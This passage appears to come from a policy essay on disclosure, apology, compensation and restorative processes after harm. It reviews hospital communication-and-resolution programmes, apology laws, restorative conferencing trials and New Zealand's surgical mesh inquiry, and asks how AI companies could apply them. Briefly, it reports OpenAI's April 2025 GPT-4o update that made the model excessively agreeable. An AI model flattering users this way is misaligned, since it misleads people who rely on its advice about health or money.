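A hospital can investigate an injury well and still leave the patient to hire a lawyer if she wants an apology or any money. In a *communication-and-resolution programme*, the hospital tells patients about harm without waiting for a complaint, explains what it found and, if poor care was to blame, offers compensation before they file a claim. Some American hospitals have worked this way for more than 20 years, long enough for researchers to measure the results.

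The programmes replace what UW Medicine's *National effort to improve responses to patient harm* (2026) calls "deny-and-defend". Under that approach, administrators who feared lawsuits told clinicians to stop all contact with patients who might have a claim. A veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, and the University of Michigan Health System were the first to try an alternative, and by 2020 more than 200 hospitals had started setting up programmes.

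### How a programme works

Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes*, set out the protocol that six Massachusetts hospitals followed. In outline, it runs like this:

1. **Finding the harm.** A clinician, patient or lawyer alerts the hospital's risk managers. An event normally qualifies if the harm is permanent, or if it leads to a longer stay, an invasive procedure or at least three outpatient visits.
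2. **Telling the patient.** The care team talks to the patient and notes the conversation in the medical record. At this stage they may know very little. A script from the Betsy Lehman Center's *Communication, Apology and Resolution (CARe)* (2022) has them say that they are sorry it happened, that they aren't yet sure why, and that they will be in touch when they learn more.
3. **Supporting those involved.** Risk managers offer the clinician coaching for the conversation and support from colleagues. The patient continues to receive care and information.
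4. **Investigating.** The hospital decides whether the harm was serious enough, whether medical care caused it, and whether that care fell below the accepted standard. If the answer to all three is yes, the hospital's insurer reviews the same questions.
5. **Explaining, apologising and offering.** Representatives of the hospital and insurer meet the patient, who may bring a lawyer. They explain the findings, apologise, ask what the patient needs, and offer compensation if the case met all three criteria. If it did not, the patient still gets an explanation and some expression of sympathy, and perhaps a waived bill.
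6. **Preventing a repeat.** The hospital passes the lessons to its safety staff.

*Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented case through these steps. A surgical team leaves a sponge inside a 75-year-old man. Investigators first attribute the error to a busy evening and a miscount, and the hospital's leaders go to his bedside to explain, apologise and tell him he deserves compensation. The patient replies that the surgeon came by that morning and blamed incompetent nurses. The leaders reopen the inquiry and learn that the nurses were experienced, and that the surgeon had shouted at them, interrupted their counts and refused to let them count again.

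Hickson and colleagues wrote the story to make a point about badly behaved surgeons, but the patient in it also had evidence that the investigators had missed.

On the scale of influence set out at the start, a patient in such a programme is heard and answered, and she shares in the decision about money because she can refuse the offer. She has no vote on whether the care was at fault, and she usually doesn't control whether her case enters the programme. *The power and pain of words* (Benjamin, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) points out that institutions set the entry criteria and that the high threshold excludes some events that matter a great deal to patients.

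### Michigan before and after

The University of Michigan Health System has disclosed errors and offered compensation since 2001. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) uses records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the health system's claims before and after the programme was fully running.

| Measure | Before | After | After ÷ before (95% confidence interval) |
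|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 (0.44–0.95) |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.22–0.58) |
| Median time from claim to resolution | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | – |
| Total liability cost | – | – | 0.41 (0.26–0.66) |
| Compensation paid to patients | – | – | 0.41 (0.26–0.67) |
| Other legal costs | – | – | 0.39 (0.22–0.67) |

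These are large changes, but the study can't establish that the programme caused them. It compares one health system with its own past, so other changes in those years could have contributed. Malpractice claims declined across Michigan in the later part of the period, for example. Without a comparison group of similar hospitals that had no programme, the study can't show how much of the health system's fall would have happened anyway.

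Michigan was also an unusually easy place to try this. The health system had its own medical staff and insurance company, and often accepted legal responsibility itself, so it did not have to persuade an outside insurer to pay people who hadn't asked for anything.

Payments to patients fell by 59%, as much as total liability costs. Michigan may have injured fewer people or received fewer weak claims, or injured people may have settled for less than they needed. Which of these happened can't be determined from liability costs alone, but it matters more to the person who was hurt than anything else in the table.

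### Massachusetts, New York and Washington State

Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, tracked the outcomes of cases in the Massachusetts programme from 2013 to 2015. Duff-Brown (2017) gives the figures in *In patient injury cases*. Of 989 events, 60 entered the programme because a patient had given notice of a lawsuit and 929 because of a reported injury or for other reasons. Only 9% met the criteria for compensation. Reviewers decided that care had met the accepted standard in about three-quarters of cases and had not caused the injury in about a third.

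So the hospitals mostly used the programme to explain bad outcomes that they judged to be nobody's fault. Mello suspects that this is why only 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit, since patients often sue because they think somebody is hiding something, and an explanation can remove that suspicion. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, and most injured patients never sue under any system.

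The hospitals found themselves not at fault in most cases, which is a reason for suspicion, although the proportion is in line with earlier research on medical injuries. The median payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 nationally for patients who won malpractice lawsuits in 2015. People who sue and win probably have worse injuries on average, and they have to pay their lawyers, so the gap isn't evidence that the hospitals underpaid. They may still have done so, because patients who accept an early offer may not know what their claims are worth.

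A year later, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) provided a better test by comparing trends at four of the Massachusetts hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of the four.

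I expect a hospital's lawyers to care most about that last result, but it also matters that the other results were modest. The controlled comparison supports the claim that honesty and early offers need not cost a hospital more, but it gives much less support to the hope that other hospitals will repeat Michigan's savings.

Hospitals elsewhere barely put the programmes into practice. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* (2016) covers 125 general surgery cases at five hospitals. According to Mello and colleagues, these hospitals got better at reporting events and talking to patients, but offered compensation in only one in six of the cases where they judged that substandard care had caused harm. They tried harder to settle when the error was obvious, the harm was serious and the family was already complaining, and otherwise paid much as before. In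 Washington State, six facilities used the process for just 30 events in 20 months.

An AI company can learn more from these failures than from the successes. The New York hospitals adopted the disclosure conversations but mostly left out the compensation offers, which are the expensive part. Staff in Massachusetts credited their better record to committed senior leaders, full-time project managers, written decision rules and a good relationship with the insurer. One of them said that paying "a lot of money" when no lawyer had written to them was a big cultural change.

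There is even less evidence about whether communication-and-resolution programmes make care safer. Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims* reported experts' warnings that nobody had yet proved a link between the programmes and safer care. A rapid review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors*, listed 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, including five about these programmes. None of the 17 measured patients' illness or deaths.

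Much of this research also comes from people close to the programmes. Kachalia worked on both the Michigan and the Massachusetts studies. He and Thomas Gallagher, a physician and advocate of the programmes, also helped write *Making healthcare safer IV* (Sokol-Hessner, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal body. That was a rapid review too, and AHRQ warns that the shortcuts in such reviews may limit the certainty of their findings (reprinted in the New York State Dental Association's *Lance's Corner*, 2025). Still, these researchers have not published only favourable results, since Mello also led the New York study.

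### What patients want from the conversation

*A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* (Shannon, Espin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,500 members of an American health plan. Nearly all wanted a hospital to disclose an error as soon as it discovered it (98.8%), to say what it would do to prevent another (98.7%) and to explain fully (97.1%). Fewer wanted an apology (87.6%). The percentages are probably on the high side, because it is easy to agree with such statements, but their order suggests that people want the facts at least as much as the apology.

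Patients who have been through a programme are less unanimous. Dijkstra, Roodbeen and colleagues (2021), in *Patients at the centre after a health care incident*, found only 16 studies in which patients or relatives had evaluated a hospital's response to harm. In one, 18 of 30 patients and relatives described a broadly positive experience with a communication-and-resolution programme. They valued hearing what the hospital was doing about safety and having the right people present.

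Another of the 16 studies gave 2,112 people invented cases with different offers of compensation. Generous offers did not necessarily make people less likely to consult a lawyer, and could make the apology and disclosure seem less candid. Benjamin and colleagues warn that the words "settlement" and "offer" can make compensation sound like hush money. They add that "resolution" describes the closing of a claims file better than anything the injured person is likely to feel.

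Shannon and colleagues also filmed 49 teams of a doctor and a nurse as they told an actress about a mistake, either an insulin overdose or a lost tissue sample. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and contained three apologies on average. All 38 American teams discussed how to prevent a repeat, though the actresses would have asked about prevention if the teams hadn't raised it. Only eight discussed compensation. That may be appropriate for a first conversation, but it means someone else has to raise the subject later.

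### Why an apology alone may backfire

Saying "sorry" can express sympathy or accept responsibility. Benjamin and colleagues contrast being sorry that someone's dog has died with apologising for running it over.

By 2019, 39 American states had passed *apology laws*, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested this in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, using a national insurer's data on eight years of claims against 90% of the country's physicians in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for physicians who did not regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for surgeons.

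The most likely explanation is that an apology can reveal a mistake. Someone who wakes up from surgery with a new injury already suspects one, but a patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may not. Once the doctor apologises, the patient knows she may have a claim, and the law gives her no other way to get an explanation or money. Many of these laws also protect only expressions of sympathy, so a cautious doctor will offer only sympathy, which tells the patient little about what happened.

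A communication-and-resolution programme addresses more of the reasons people sue than an apology law does. Hickson and colleagues list conflicting accounts, suspicion of a cover-up and fear that the same thing will happen to someone else. An investigation with an honest report can address all of these, and an offer of compensation helps with the bills. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, but they are hard to compare. McMichael and colleagues measured the effect of a law and could not observe which doctors apologised, while the Massachusetts study can't separate the effects of the explanation, the apology and the money. The rapid review of complaints and claims treats apology laws and these programmes as one type of intervention, which is a mistake if their effects differ this much.

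### Legal duties to tell patients

Programmes that depend on goodwill reach only the patients of willing hospitals. Two jurisdictions have gone further and made disclosure a legal duty.

In England, the *duty of candour* has applied to NHS bodies since 2014 and to other registered providers since 2015. After an incident that causes death or passes a set threshold of harm, the provider must tell the patient or their representative in person as soon as reasonably practicable. It must give a true account of what it knows, say what further inquiries it will make, apologise, and follow up in writing. The Australian state of Victoria introduced a similar duty in November 2022. Hospitals there must give patients who suffer serious harm a written account of the facts, an apology, and a description of the steps they will take to prevent a repeat. Neither duty requires providers to offer compensation.

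*Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) summarises a study of the Victorian law. The study found that the law helped make hospitals' responses more reliable, but that staff struggled to apply its rigid requirements to complicated cases. Benjamin and Gallagher also worry that legal mandates encourage hospitals to comply only as a formality.

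The United States has taken a weaker approach. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, now requires hospitals to state each year whether they have an evidence-based communication-and-resolution programme and whether they report measures of its performance to their board. The first deadline was 18 May 2026, and more than 5,000 facilities had to answer, according to UW Medicine.

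Hospitals are not penalised for answering "no", according to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions For Patient Safety Structural Measure* (2026). The questions about the programme belong to one of five groups, each worth a point, and CMS publishes only the total. A hospital with no programme could therefore score four out of five, and patients could not tell which point it had lost.

The most radical part of the measure is a definition in the same document, which describes a serious safety event as one that the clinical team "OR the patient" judges to have caused harm above a certain level. Read literally, this gives the patient a say in how serious the event was, even if her doctors disagree. The definition applies to a rule about alerting hospital leaders to confirmed events, so it may change little in practice, but an AI company could readily copy the wording into its severity scale.

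Benjamin and Gallagher concluded in March 2026 that hospitals are widely committed to the idea but few carry it out reliably. Sokol-Hessner, Adams and colleagues had reached much the same view in *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025). They knew of no organisation that measured its programme comprehensively, and some feared that lawyers would obtain any count of harmed patients. Gallagher told UW Medicine that most hospitals with a programme are "flying blind" about how well it works. Medicine has an explicit duty to its patients and has worked on this for two decades, so companies with no such duty may do worse.

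### What an AI company would have to do

For an AI company, most of the work of disclosure and redress is finding the people it has harmed. Deployers can often identify them more easily. A police force knows whom it arrested after a face match, and a benefits office knows whose claim its software rejected. Fargo's police had Lipps's name on a warrant. They could have told her how they came to suspect her, investigated, and made her an offer without any help from Clearview. Instead the chief apologised for the effect on trust in the community. The apology was close to the sympathetic kind of "sorry" and was not addressed to Lipps.

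A chatbot's developer would first work out which version of the model misbehaved, when, and in what kinds of conversation. It would then have to preserve the relevant logs before they were routinely deleted. Next it could use software to search those conversations for signs of serious consequences, such as a user saying she has stopped taking her medication, and have people check the results.

This is a big job but probably not impossible. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it can evidently look for such conversations at scale. Among 500 million weekly users, roughly the number in spring 2025, that share would be 350,000 people. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 58,000 hours, or a year for 30 people. Most of those users would have been unwell whatever the chatbot told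 them, and reviewers could not always tell them from users the chatbot had harmed. A serious objection is that reviewers would be reading some of the most private conversations people have. The company could reduce the intrusion by asking users for permission first.

Notification would need more care than in a hospital, where a clinician can sit down with the patient. An email about someone's delusions could frighten them or be read by someone who shares their computer. A plain notice to everyone who used the faulty version would avoid singling anyone out. It could give the dates, describe the fault, and suggest that anyone who relied on the chatbot's advice to make decisions about their health or money check those decisions with someone qualified. It should also include a way to report harm, which relatives and other non-users could use too. The company could then investigate individual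 cases with the consent of the people concerned.

Early offers raise the hardest question, because nobody has settled what counts as substandard conduct for a chatbot. The Massachusetts hospitals paid when care fell below the accepted standard, and doctors have at least a rough idea of what that standard is. An AI company could start with its own published rules for model behaviour and its own tests before release, and pay when it had ignored them and serious harm followed. But the company would be judging itself, without anything like the earlier research that makes the hospitals' self-assessments somewhat credible, so an outside reviewer should decide whether those conditions were met.

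I doubt the hospital figures can show whether honesty would be as affordable for AI companies as it was for hospitals. Injured patients could already sue for malpractice, so an early offer often replaced a more expensive claim. Courts have decided far less about liability for what a chatbot says, and many harmed users don't know they have anything to claim for. Disclosure would tell them. In that respect they resemble the patients of non-surgeons in the apology-law study, who filed more lawsuits. Disclosure may not save AI companies money, and the better argument for it is that people can't protect themselves from a harm they haven't heard about.

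### OpenAI and the sycophantic update

OpenAI's response to the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable is a useful comparison because the company was unusually open about the causes. It published two explanations within days. In the second, it said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, which it conceded was the wrong decision.

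OpenAI's public disclosure compares well with the corporate statements that Richards and colleagues collected, nearly all of which were evasive or came only when somebody asked. The company gave facts, accepted responsibility and listed changes, including a promise to let behavioural problems block a launch. A Massachusetts risk manager might even have read the disclosure as an admission that the company had fallen below a reasonable standard.

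She would then have asked which people were hurt. The two explanations did not describe looking for users who had acted on the model's advice, contacting them or making them an offer. Withdrawing the update halted the harm, and the new tests may prevent similar harm, but someone who had stopped taking medication would have had to come across a blog post to learn that the advice came from a faulty model. In the terms of Hopkins and colleagues, OpenAI provided recourse and prevention but not repair or reparation.

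OpenAI can contact individual users when it wants to. In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used, including names and email addresses of people with accounts on OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI said it was notifying the affected organisations and users directly. This was a security breach at a supplier, and companies have long been used to laws that require them to tell people about stolen data. No similar law covers bad advice from a chatbot, and there does not seem to be a public example of an AI developer writing to the people who received it.

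## Restorative meetings and inquiries, and what they achieve

A *restorative process* is a voluntary procedure in which a facilitator helps the harmed and responsible parties work out together who was harmed, what they need and who must act. It differs from a communication-and-resolution programme, in which the hospital investigates and then tells the patient what it concluded.

The strongest evidence comes from criminal justice, where researchers have randomly assigned cases to a *restorative conference*, a planned meeting of the offender, the victim and people close to them. There is much less evidence about meetings where the responsible party is an organisation. New Zealand's inquiry into injuries from surgical mesh is the closest case.

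### From consent to follow-up

Make-it-Right, a San Francisco programme, offers conferences to 13- to 17-year-olds who would otherwise face felony charges for offences such as burglary or car theft. Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog (2024), in *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?*, describe the procedure:

1. **Consent.** The victim must agree before anyone offers the programme to the young person. The young person and their parents can refuse and go to court instead.
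2. **Suitability.** A coordinator from an outside organisation meets the young person and decides whether she would feel confident putting them in front of the victim. Anyone who denies responsibility goes back to the prosecutor, who never learns why.
3. **Preparation.** Over three or four meetings, the young person writes a letter of apology. The coordinator meets the victim separately to explain what to expect.
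4. **The meeting.** The young person reads out the letter. Everyone then discusses the harm to the victim, the family, the community and the young person, and how to address it.
5. **Agreement.** All parties sign a plan, which may include payment to the victim, community service, tutoring or therapy. If they can't agree on one, even after further meetings, the case returns to the prosecutor.
6. **Follow-up.** A monitor from a second organisation meets the young person every week. The prosecutor files no charges against those who finish, and charges those who don't.

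The meeting lasts about two hours. To prepare for it, the coordinator spends about five hours with the young person, two or three with the victim and the young person's family, and another hour with each participant the day before. A victim who prefers not to attend can send a statement, and a relative, a friend or someone who has experienced a similar crime attends in her place.

A victim who attends helps decide the redress, because the plan needs her signature. She has less say over whether anything wrong happened, since a young person who disputes the wrongdoing never reaches the meeting. Her formal role ends when she signs, so someone else has to make sure the young person carries out the plan.

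### Ten randomised trials

Strang, Sherman and colleagues (2013), in *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims*, combined ten trials from Australia, Britain and the United States for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies. The trials covered 1,879 offenders, and researchers interviewed 734 victims. In every case, the offender and victim had both agreed to meet before they were randomly assigned to a meeting or a comparison group. Most offenders in the comparison groups went through the ordinary justice system.

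Over the next two years, offenders assigned to a conference reoffended slightly less often, by 0.155 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). They reoffended less in nine of the ten trials, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. The conferences were still worth the money in the seven British trials, where the crimes prevented would have cost about eight times as much as the conferences.

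The differences for victims were often larger. The table gives Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome for victims | Trials | Assigned to a conference | Comparison group | Size of difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with how the system handled the case | Canberra | 60% | 46% | 0.33 |
| Satisfied with how the system handled the case | Britain, all seven | 72% | 60% | 0.30 |
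| Satisfied with how the system handled the case | Indianapolis | 92% | 68% | 0.93 |
| Received an apology | Canberra | 72% | 19% | 1.33 |
| Received an apology | London, burglary | 96% | 7% | 3.18 |
| Received an apology they thought sincere | London, burglary | 57% | 7% | 1.58 |
| Received an apology they thought sincere | London, robbery | 79% | 11% | 1.88 |
| Would harm the offender if they had the chance | Canberra, violent crime | 9% | 45% | 1.17 |
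| Would harm the offender if they had the chance | London, robbery | 3% | 14% | 0.92 |

Conferences produce more apologies than court hearings partly because they set aside time for them. It is more impressive that so many victims believed the apology, and that so few still wanted to hurt the person who had attacked them. Harsher punishment reduces that desire less dependably. In *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, two of three studies linked severe sentences to weaker feelings of revenge, and the third found no difference several years after the trial.

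Conferences also seem to reduce post-traumatic stress. In the London trials, 192 victims of burglary or robbery completed a standard questionnaire within a month of the conference or the ordinary procedure. Symptoms at a clinical level were 49% less common among those assigned to a conference as well as court than among those assigned to the ordinary procedure. Strang and colleagues give effect sizes of 0.31 soon after the case and 0.34 six months later, both just short of statistical significance. Nobody had measured the victims' symptoms before random assignment, so some of the difference could have existed from the start.

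Evidence about victims is generally weaker than evidence about offenders, because the researchers randomly assigned offenders or cases and then interviewed the victims they could reach. In London they interviewed victims in 59% of conference cases but only 42% of the others. If satisfied victims were more willing to talk, the two groups may not be comparable.

Two of the reviewers had helped to run nine of the trials. This is less worrying because independent researchers analysed the seven British trials and found better results on reoffending than the reviewers found in the two they analysed themselves.

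Some outcomes were worse than the averages suggest. Many Aboriginal offenders took part in the Canberra trial of young property offenders, and Strang and colleagues describe the effect on their reoffending as "extremely toxic". Some of the most dissatisfied victims had expected a conference that never took place. Of the Canberra victims who wanted money, only 16% of the conference group and 12% of the court group received any.

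Newer reviews find stronger evidence that restorative programmes benefit victims than that they reduce crime. *Restorative justice programs and practices in juvenile justice* (Kimbrell, Wilson and Olaghere, 2023) combined 57 studies of many kinds of restorative programme for young offenders. On average the programmes reduced delinquency by a small to moderate amount (0.23 standard deviations), but in the randomised studies the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Results for victims, such as satisfaction and a sense of fairness, were more promising.

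*The Psychological Impact of Restorative Justice Practices on Victims of Crimes* (Nascimento, Andrade and de Castro Rodrigues, 2022) reviewed 35 studies from 11 countries. It found consistent reports of less anger, less fear and fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, although 18 of the studies were purely qualitative. Some young victims said that their parents had dominated the meeting, which suggests that a poorly run meeting can give too little say to the person it is meant to help.

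### Only willing people take part

These trials can't show how a conference would affect victims or offenders who did not want to meet. Strang and colleagues excluded two experiments in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, in which researchers assigned cases before asking for consent. Most of the offenders assigned to a conference refused. The reviewers also consider it arguably unethical to hold a conference without consent, so researchers are unlikely ever to collect this evidence.

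Shem-Tov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning 143 young people before asking whether they would take part in Make-it-Right. Of the 99 assigned to the programme, 81% enrolled and 53% completed it. Within six months, 43% of the control group had been arrested again, and the rate among those assigned to the programme was 19 percentage points lower. A large difference remained after four years. But the control group had only 44 members, and the six-month data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 2 to 35 percentage points.

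The control group also faced prosecution, while those who completed the programme avoided charges and received about six months of support, so the meeting itself may account for only part of the benefit. The threat of a felony charge probably also helps explain the high enrolment, since even a voluntary meeting can depend on the offender having something worse to avoid.

Restorative meetings may harm victims more often than published research suggests. *Separating the “Deed” From the “Done-To”*, a study of how communicating with an offender changes victims' view of themselves, notes that very few researchers have looked for negative effects. Victims who had a bad experience may decline interviews, and practitioners may hold back cases they expect to go badly.

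### New Zealand's inquiry into surgical mesh

Surgeons implant mesh to support weakened tissue, mainly in patients with hernias or pelvic floor disorders. The mesh has left some people with constant pain, infections or difficulty walking. Several countries held conventional inquiries into these injuries, but New Zealand's Ministry of Health tried a restorative one.

In 2018 the ministry, with help from the patient group Mesh Down Under, surveyed people about how they wanted to share their experiences. In 2019 it commissioned a restorative justice team at Victoria University of Wellington. The ministry, the patient group and the university then designed the process together. *Healing after harm* (Wailling, Wilkinson and Marshall, 2020) describes how it worked.

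People could attend a *listening circle*, where participants passed around an object and only the person holding it could speak. Facilitators first agreed ground rules with the group, including confidentiality and a fair share of the time. In later rounds, participants described the harm, what might repair it and what they needed. Representatives of the institutions responsible for the harm, or for putting it right, came to listen. People too ill to travel could meet privately in hospital or at home, and anyone could submit a written account and include pictures or videos.

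More than 600 injured people took part between August and October 2019, either at one of 32 forums or through the database of written accounts, according to the Ministry of Health's *Ngā korero a ngā mōrehu*. The university team published the participants' accounts that December in *Hearing and responding to the stories of survivors of surgical mesh* (Wailling, Marshall and Wilkinson, 2019). The planning phase produced 19 actions for a ministry-led group, which included a patient representative, to carry out.

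For the 2020 evaluation, Wailling and colleagues surveyed participants and interviewed some of those who had listened to them. Of the patients and relatives invited, 215 (50.8%) replied. Most had felt heard, safe and respected. They were much less sure that anything would follow, and knew little about progress on the 19 actions, which the pandemic had delayed. Mesh Down Under had already asked where the "tangible concrete commitments" were in *Surgical Mesh Restorative Justice Report Finally Released* (2019). After the survey, the state accident insurer apologised and began to review claims it had declined.

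The evaluation had no comparison group, and the team that ran the process also evaluated it. The half who did not reply may have had worse experiences. The results are therefore evidence that many people can find such an inquiry worthwhile, but weaker evidence that it works better than a conventional one.

### What helped, and what made things worse

In *Humanising Government Inquiry* (October 2026), Wailling, Middleton and colleagues examined why the process had helped some people more than others. They reanalysed the survey and 15 interviews, nine of them with people from responsible institutions or professions. They also used a researcher's diary and interviews with eight people who guide restorative work in New Zealand's health system. They identified three things that reduced compounded harm.

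The first was *collaborative, facilitated design*. Facilitators reviewed their questions after every circle and changed those that had upset people. Both sides valued having a facilitator but disagreed about the role. Some institutional representatives wanted neutrality and thought that facilitators had at times become advocates for patients. The facilitators replied that nobody could be compassionate and neutral at once, and said their job was to take the side of everyone present.

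*Dignified storytelling* meant that people chose how, when and with whom to share their experiences. The circles attracted 260 people, nearly twice as many as expected, but 485 used the written database. Some 140 people used more than one option. One interviewee had been too distressed by some past events to sit in the same room as those responsible, and felt more powerful writing about the events. Most institutional representatives said listening without defending themselves had motivated them to act.

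The third was *trauma-responsive support*, which had mixed results. Participants got much of their support from other injured people in the circles. Few used the formal services offered, and some needed far more intensive care than was available. One patient wrote that "the triggers went on for months".

The process itself caused some compounded harm. Some women were distressed by sharing a circle with men, or by finding that private meetings were hard to get. Others resented being sent back for help to the institutions that had dismissed their injuries. Listening was also hard, as some representatives faced personal abuse and one facilitator nearly burned out after the first round of circles.

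Patients distinguished the injury from the way doctors and institutions treated them afterwards. One wrote that the physical injury was tolerable, but that two specialists' refusal to consider that it existed was far worse. Patients most often complained that doctors had told them their symptoms were "in their head". A circle could address this directly, because other patients and senior officials heard the account and believed it.

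But the two sides never agreed on what had failed. Patients typically blamed careless or greedy doctors and manufacturers, and rarely accepted that "the system" was responsible. Most representatives thought the harm had come from many factors they could not control. Some patients called what had happened to them "medical rape", a term that representatives usually dismissed as emotive and shaming. The process put the patients' own definition of the failure on public record but did not require the institutions to adopt it.

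By October 2026, most of the recommendations had progressed or been completed. But a change in political priorities had halted work on legislation for medical products, and there had still been no public apology. The inaction reignited conflict between patients and officials. Wailling and colleagues warn that any inquiry, restorative or adversarial, can do further harm if it raises hopes of reform that nobody has the will or money to carry out.

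The recommendations, such as better surgical training, specialist clinics and tighter oversight of devices, resembled those of conventional inquiries abroad. The restorative approach seems to have changed how people felt treated more than what they got. It also lacked the last step of the San Francisco programme, in which a teenager who ignores the agreement faces a felony charge. A ministry that misses its commitments faces mainly criticism.

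### Conferences for online harm

Research on restorative responses to online abuse is mostly about whether people would want them. Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi (2023), in *Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities*, interviewed 23 players of the video game Overwatch, including victims, offenders and moderators. The usual response to abuse was to remove a message or ban the offender, which did little for the victim. The interviews revealed needs that a restorative process might meet, but also cultural, technical and practical obstacles. Moderators would need time and training, and many players were used to thinking of justice as punishment.

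The study examined attitudes and existing practice, so it can't show whether online conferences reduce distress or abuse. An offender who uses a throwaway account can also leave the process more easily than a teenager facing a felony charge.

Harm from AI-generated images is a more promising case for restorative meetings when the people involved know each other. After the fake nude images at Westfield's high school, a trained facilitator could have arranged a meeting between the girls and whoever made the images, if the girls wanted one and the offender admitted making them. Such a meeting can address what one person did to another, but it leaves out the company behind the software, which shouldn't be able to use the meeting to avoid questions about its product.

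### Could an AI company take part?

There seems to be no public example of an AI developer holding a restorative conference or inquiry with people its system harmed. The closest precedent in software is probably the restorative programme for British sub-postmasters whom the Post Office blamed for losses shown by its faulty Horizon accounting system.

A company would first have to decide who speaks for it. A public relations officer knows little about the failure, and the engineer who trained the model may have had no say in its release. In the mesh inquiry, some public servants resented having to answer for surgery, much of which had taken place in private hospitals. One felt unable to speak simply as a person because they "could never not be a public servant supporting a Minister". An AI company should therefore send someone who took part in the decision to release the system and someone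 with authority to agree to a remedy. Any deployer involved should attend too. In Lipps's case, a meeting with Clearview alone would leave out the detectives who treated its match as proof.

Whether an institution's remorse means anything is less clear. Strang and colleagues left out trials involving shoplifting from businesses because the offender had not met anyone whose suffering they could empathise with. The same difficulty arises when the offender is a company, since a company can't feel ashamed. Its employees can, and one patient in New Zealand felt heard because a chief nurse had tears in her eyes, but an employee's sorrow doesn't bind the employer. A company's sincerity is better judged by whether it admits facts that hurt its interests and commits itself to something burdensome, neither of which an apology written by its chatbot would do.

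The company would also have to accept responsibility before the meeting, as offenders in the trials did. Fargo, which denies all of Lipps's allegations, would not pass the suitability test used in San Francisco. If a city or company still disputes that anything went wrong, a meeting risks exposing the harmed person to another denial. She would be better off with an independent investigation first.

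Lawyers will usually advise against admissions, and they have some reason to. One participant in the mesh study pointed out that someone who admits a mistake in a confidential meeting can't later take a different position under cross-examination in a coroner's court. Fear of being shamed by coroners or the media also discouraged people from expressing remorse. The parties could agree in writing that neither side may use what the other says at the meeting as evidence. That agreement should not cover existing logs, test results or other records, or a company could use a meeting to hide them. A company that still can't speak freely could hold the meeting after settling the claim, though the harmed person might then wait years for an explanation.

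When an AI system harms thousands of people, holding individual conferences would be slow. Judging by the San Francisco figures, each conference takes at least 12 hours of a coordinator's time, so 10,000 cases would occupy about 70 coordinators for a year, not counting follow-up. New Zealand's circles averaged roughly eight patients each. At that size, 10,000 people would need 1,250 circles, far more than any senior executive could attend.

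A company could offer individual meetings to those with the most serious injuries, circles to people with similar experiences, and a written or recorded option to everyone. People should be able to choose the written option without losing influence over the outcome. Circles may be particularly useful for AI harms, because someone whose delusions a chatbot encouraged may never have met anyone else with that experience. Some of these people will be unwell, and the company should pay for the clinical support they would need before and after the meeting.

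The most serious risk is that companies will offer meetings instead of compensation because meetings cost less. The evidence gives little support for replacing one with the other. In eight of the ten trials in the Campbell review, conferences were added to the usual response or were an alternative to other diversion programmes. These trials had better results on average than the two in which conferences replaced prosecution, although the difference could be due to chance. New Zealand's mesh patients could not sue doctors or manufacturers, and those who still lacked compensation, psychological care or surgery to remove the mesh could see the process as unjust, even if the facilitators had listened well.

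An AI company should therefore never require people to give up a claim in order to attend a meeting, or reduce an offer because they attended one. An independent body should choose the facilitators, even if the company pays them. Any agreement should name the person responsible for each action and set a deadline. Someone outside the company should check progress and report it to everyone who took part. The prospect of a fixed payment or a referral to a regulator for missing a deadline would give the company a reason to keep the agreement, much as the threat of prosecution does for a teenager in San Francisco.

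## Ombudsmen, regulators and other independent complaint bodies

A company can decline to investigate a complaint, to apologise or to meet the person it harmed. That person then needs someone outside the company who can make it respond and who costs less than a lawsuit. In banking, energy and public services, this is often an ombudsman. Regulators also accept complaints, but many have no duty to decide whether a company wronged the person complaining.

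### How a British ombudsman decides a case

The British Parliament set up an ombudsman to settle disputes between financial firms and their customers. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *What to expect* describes most of the steps:

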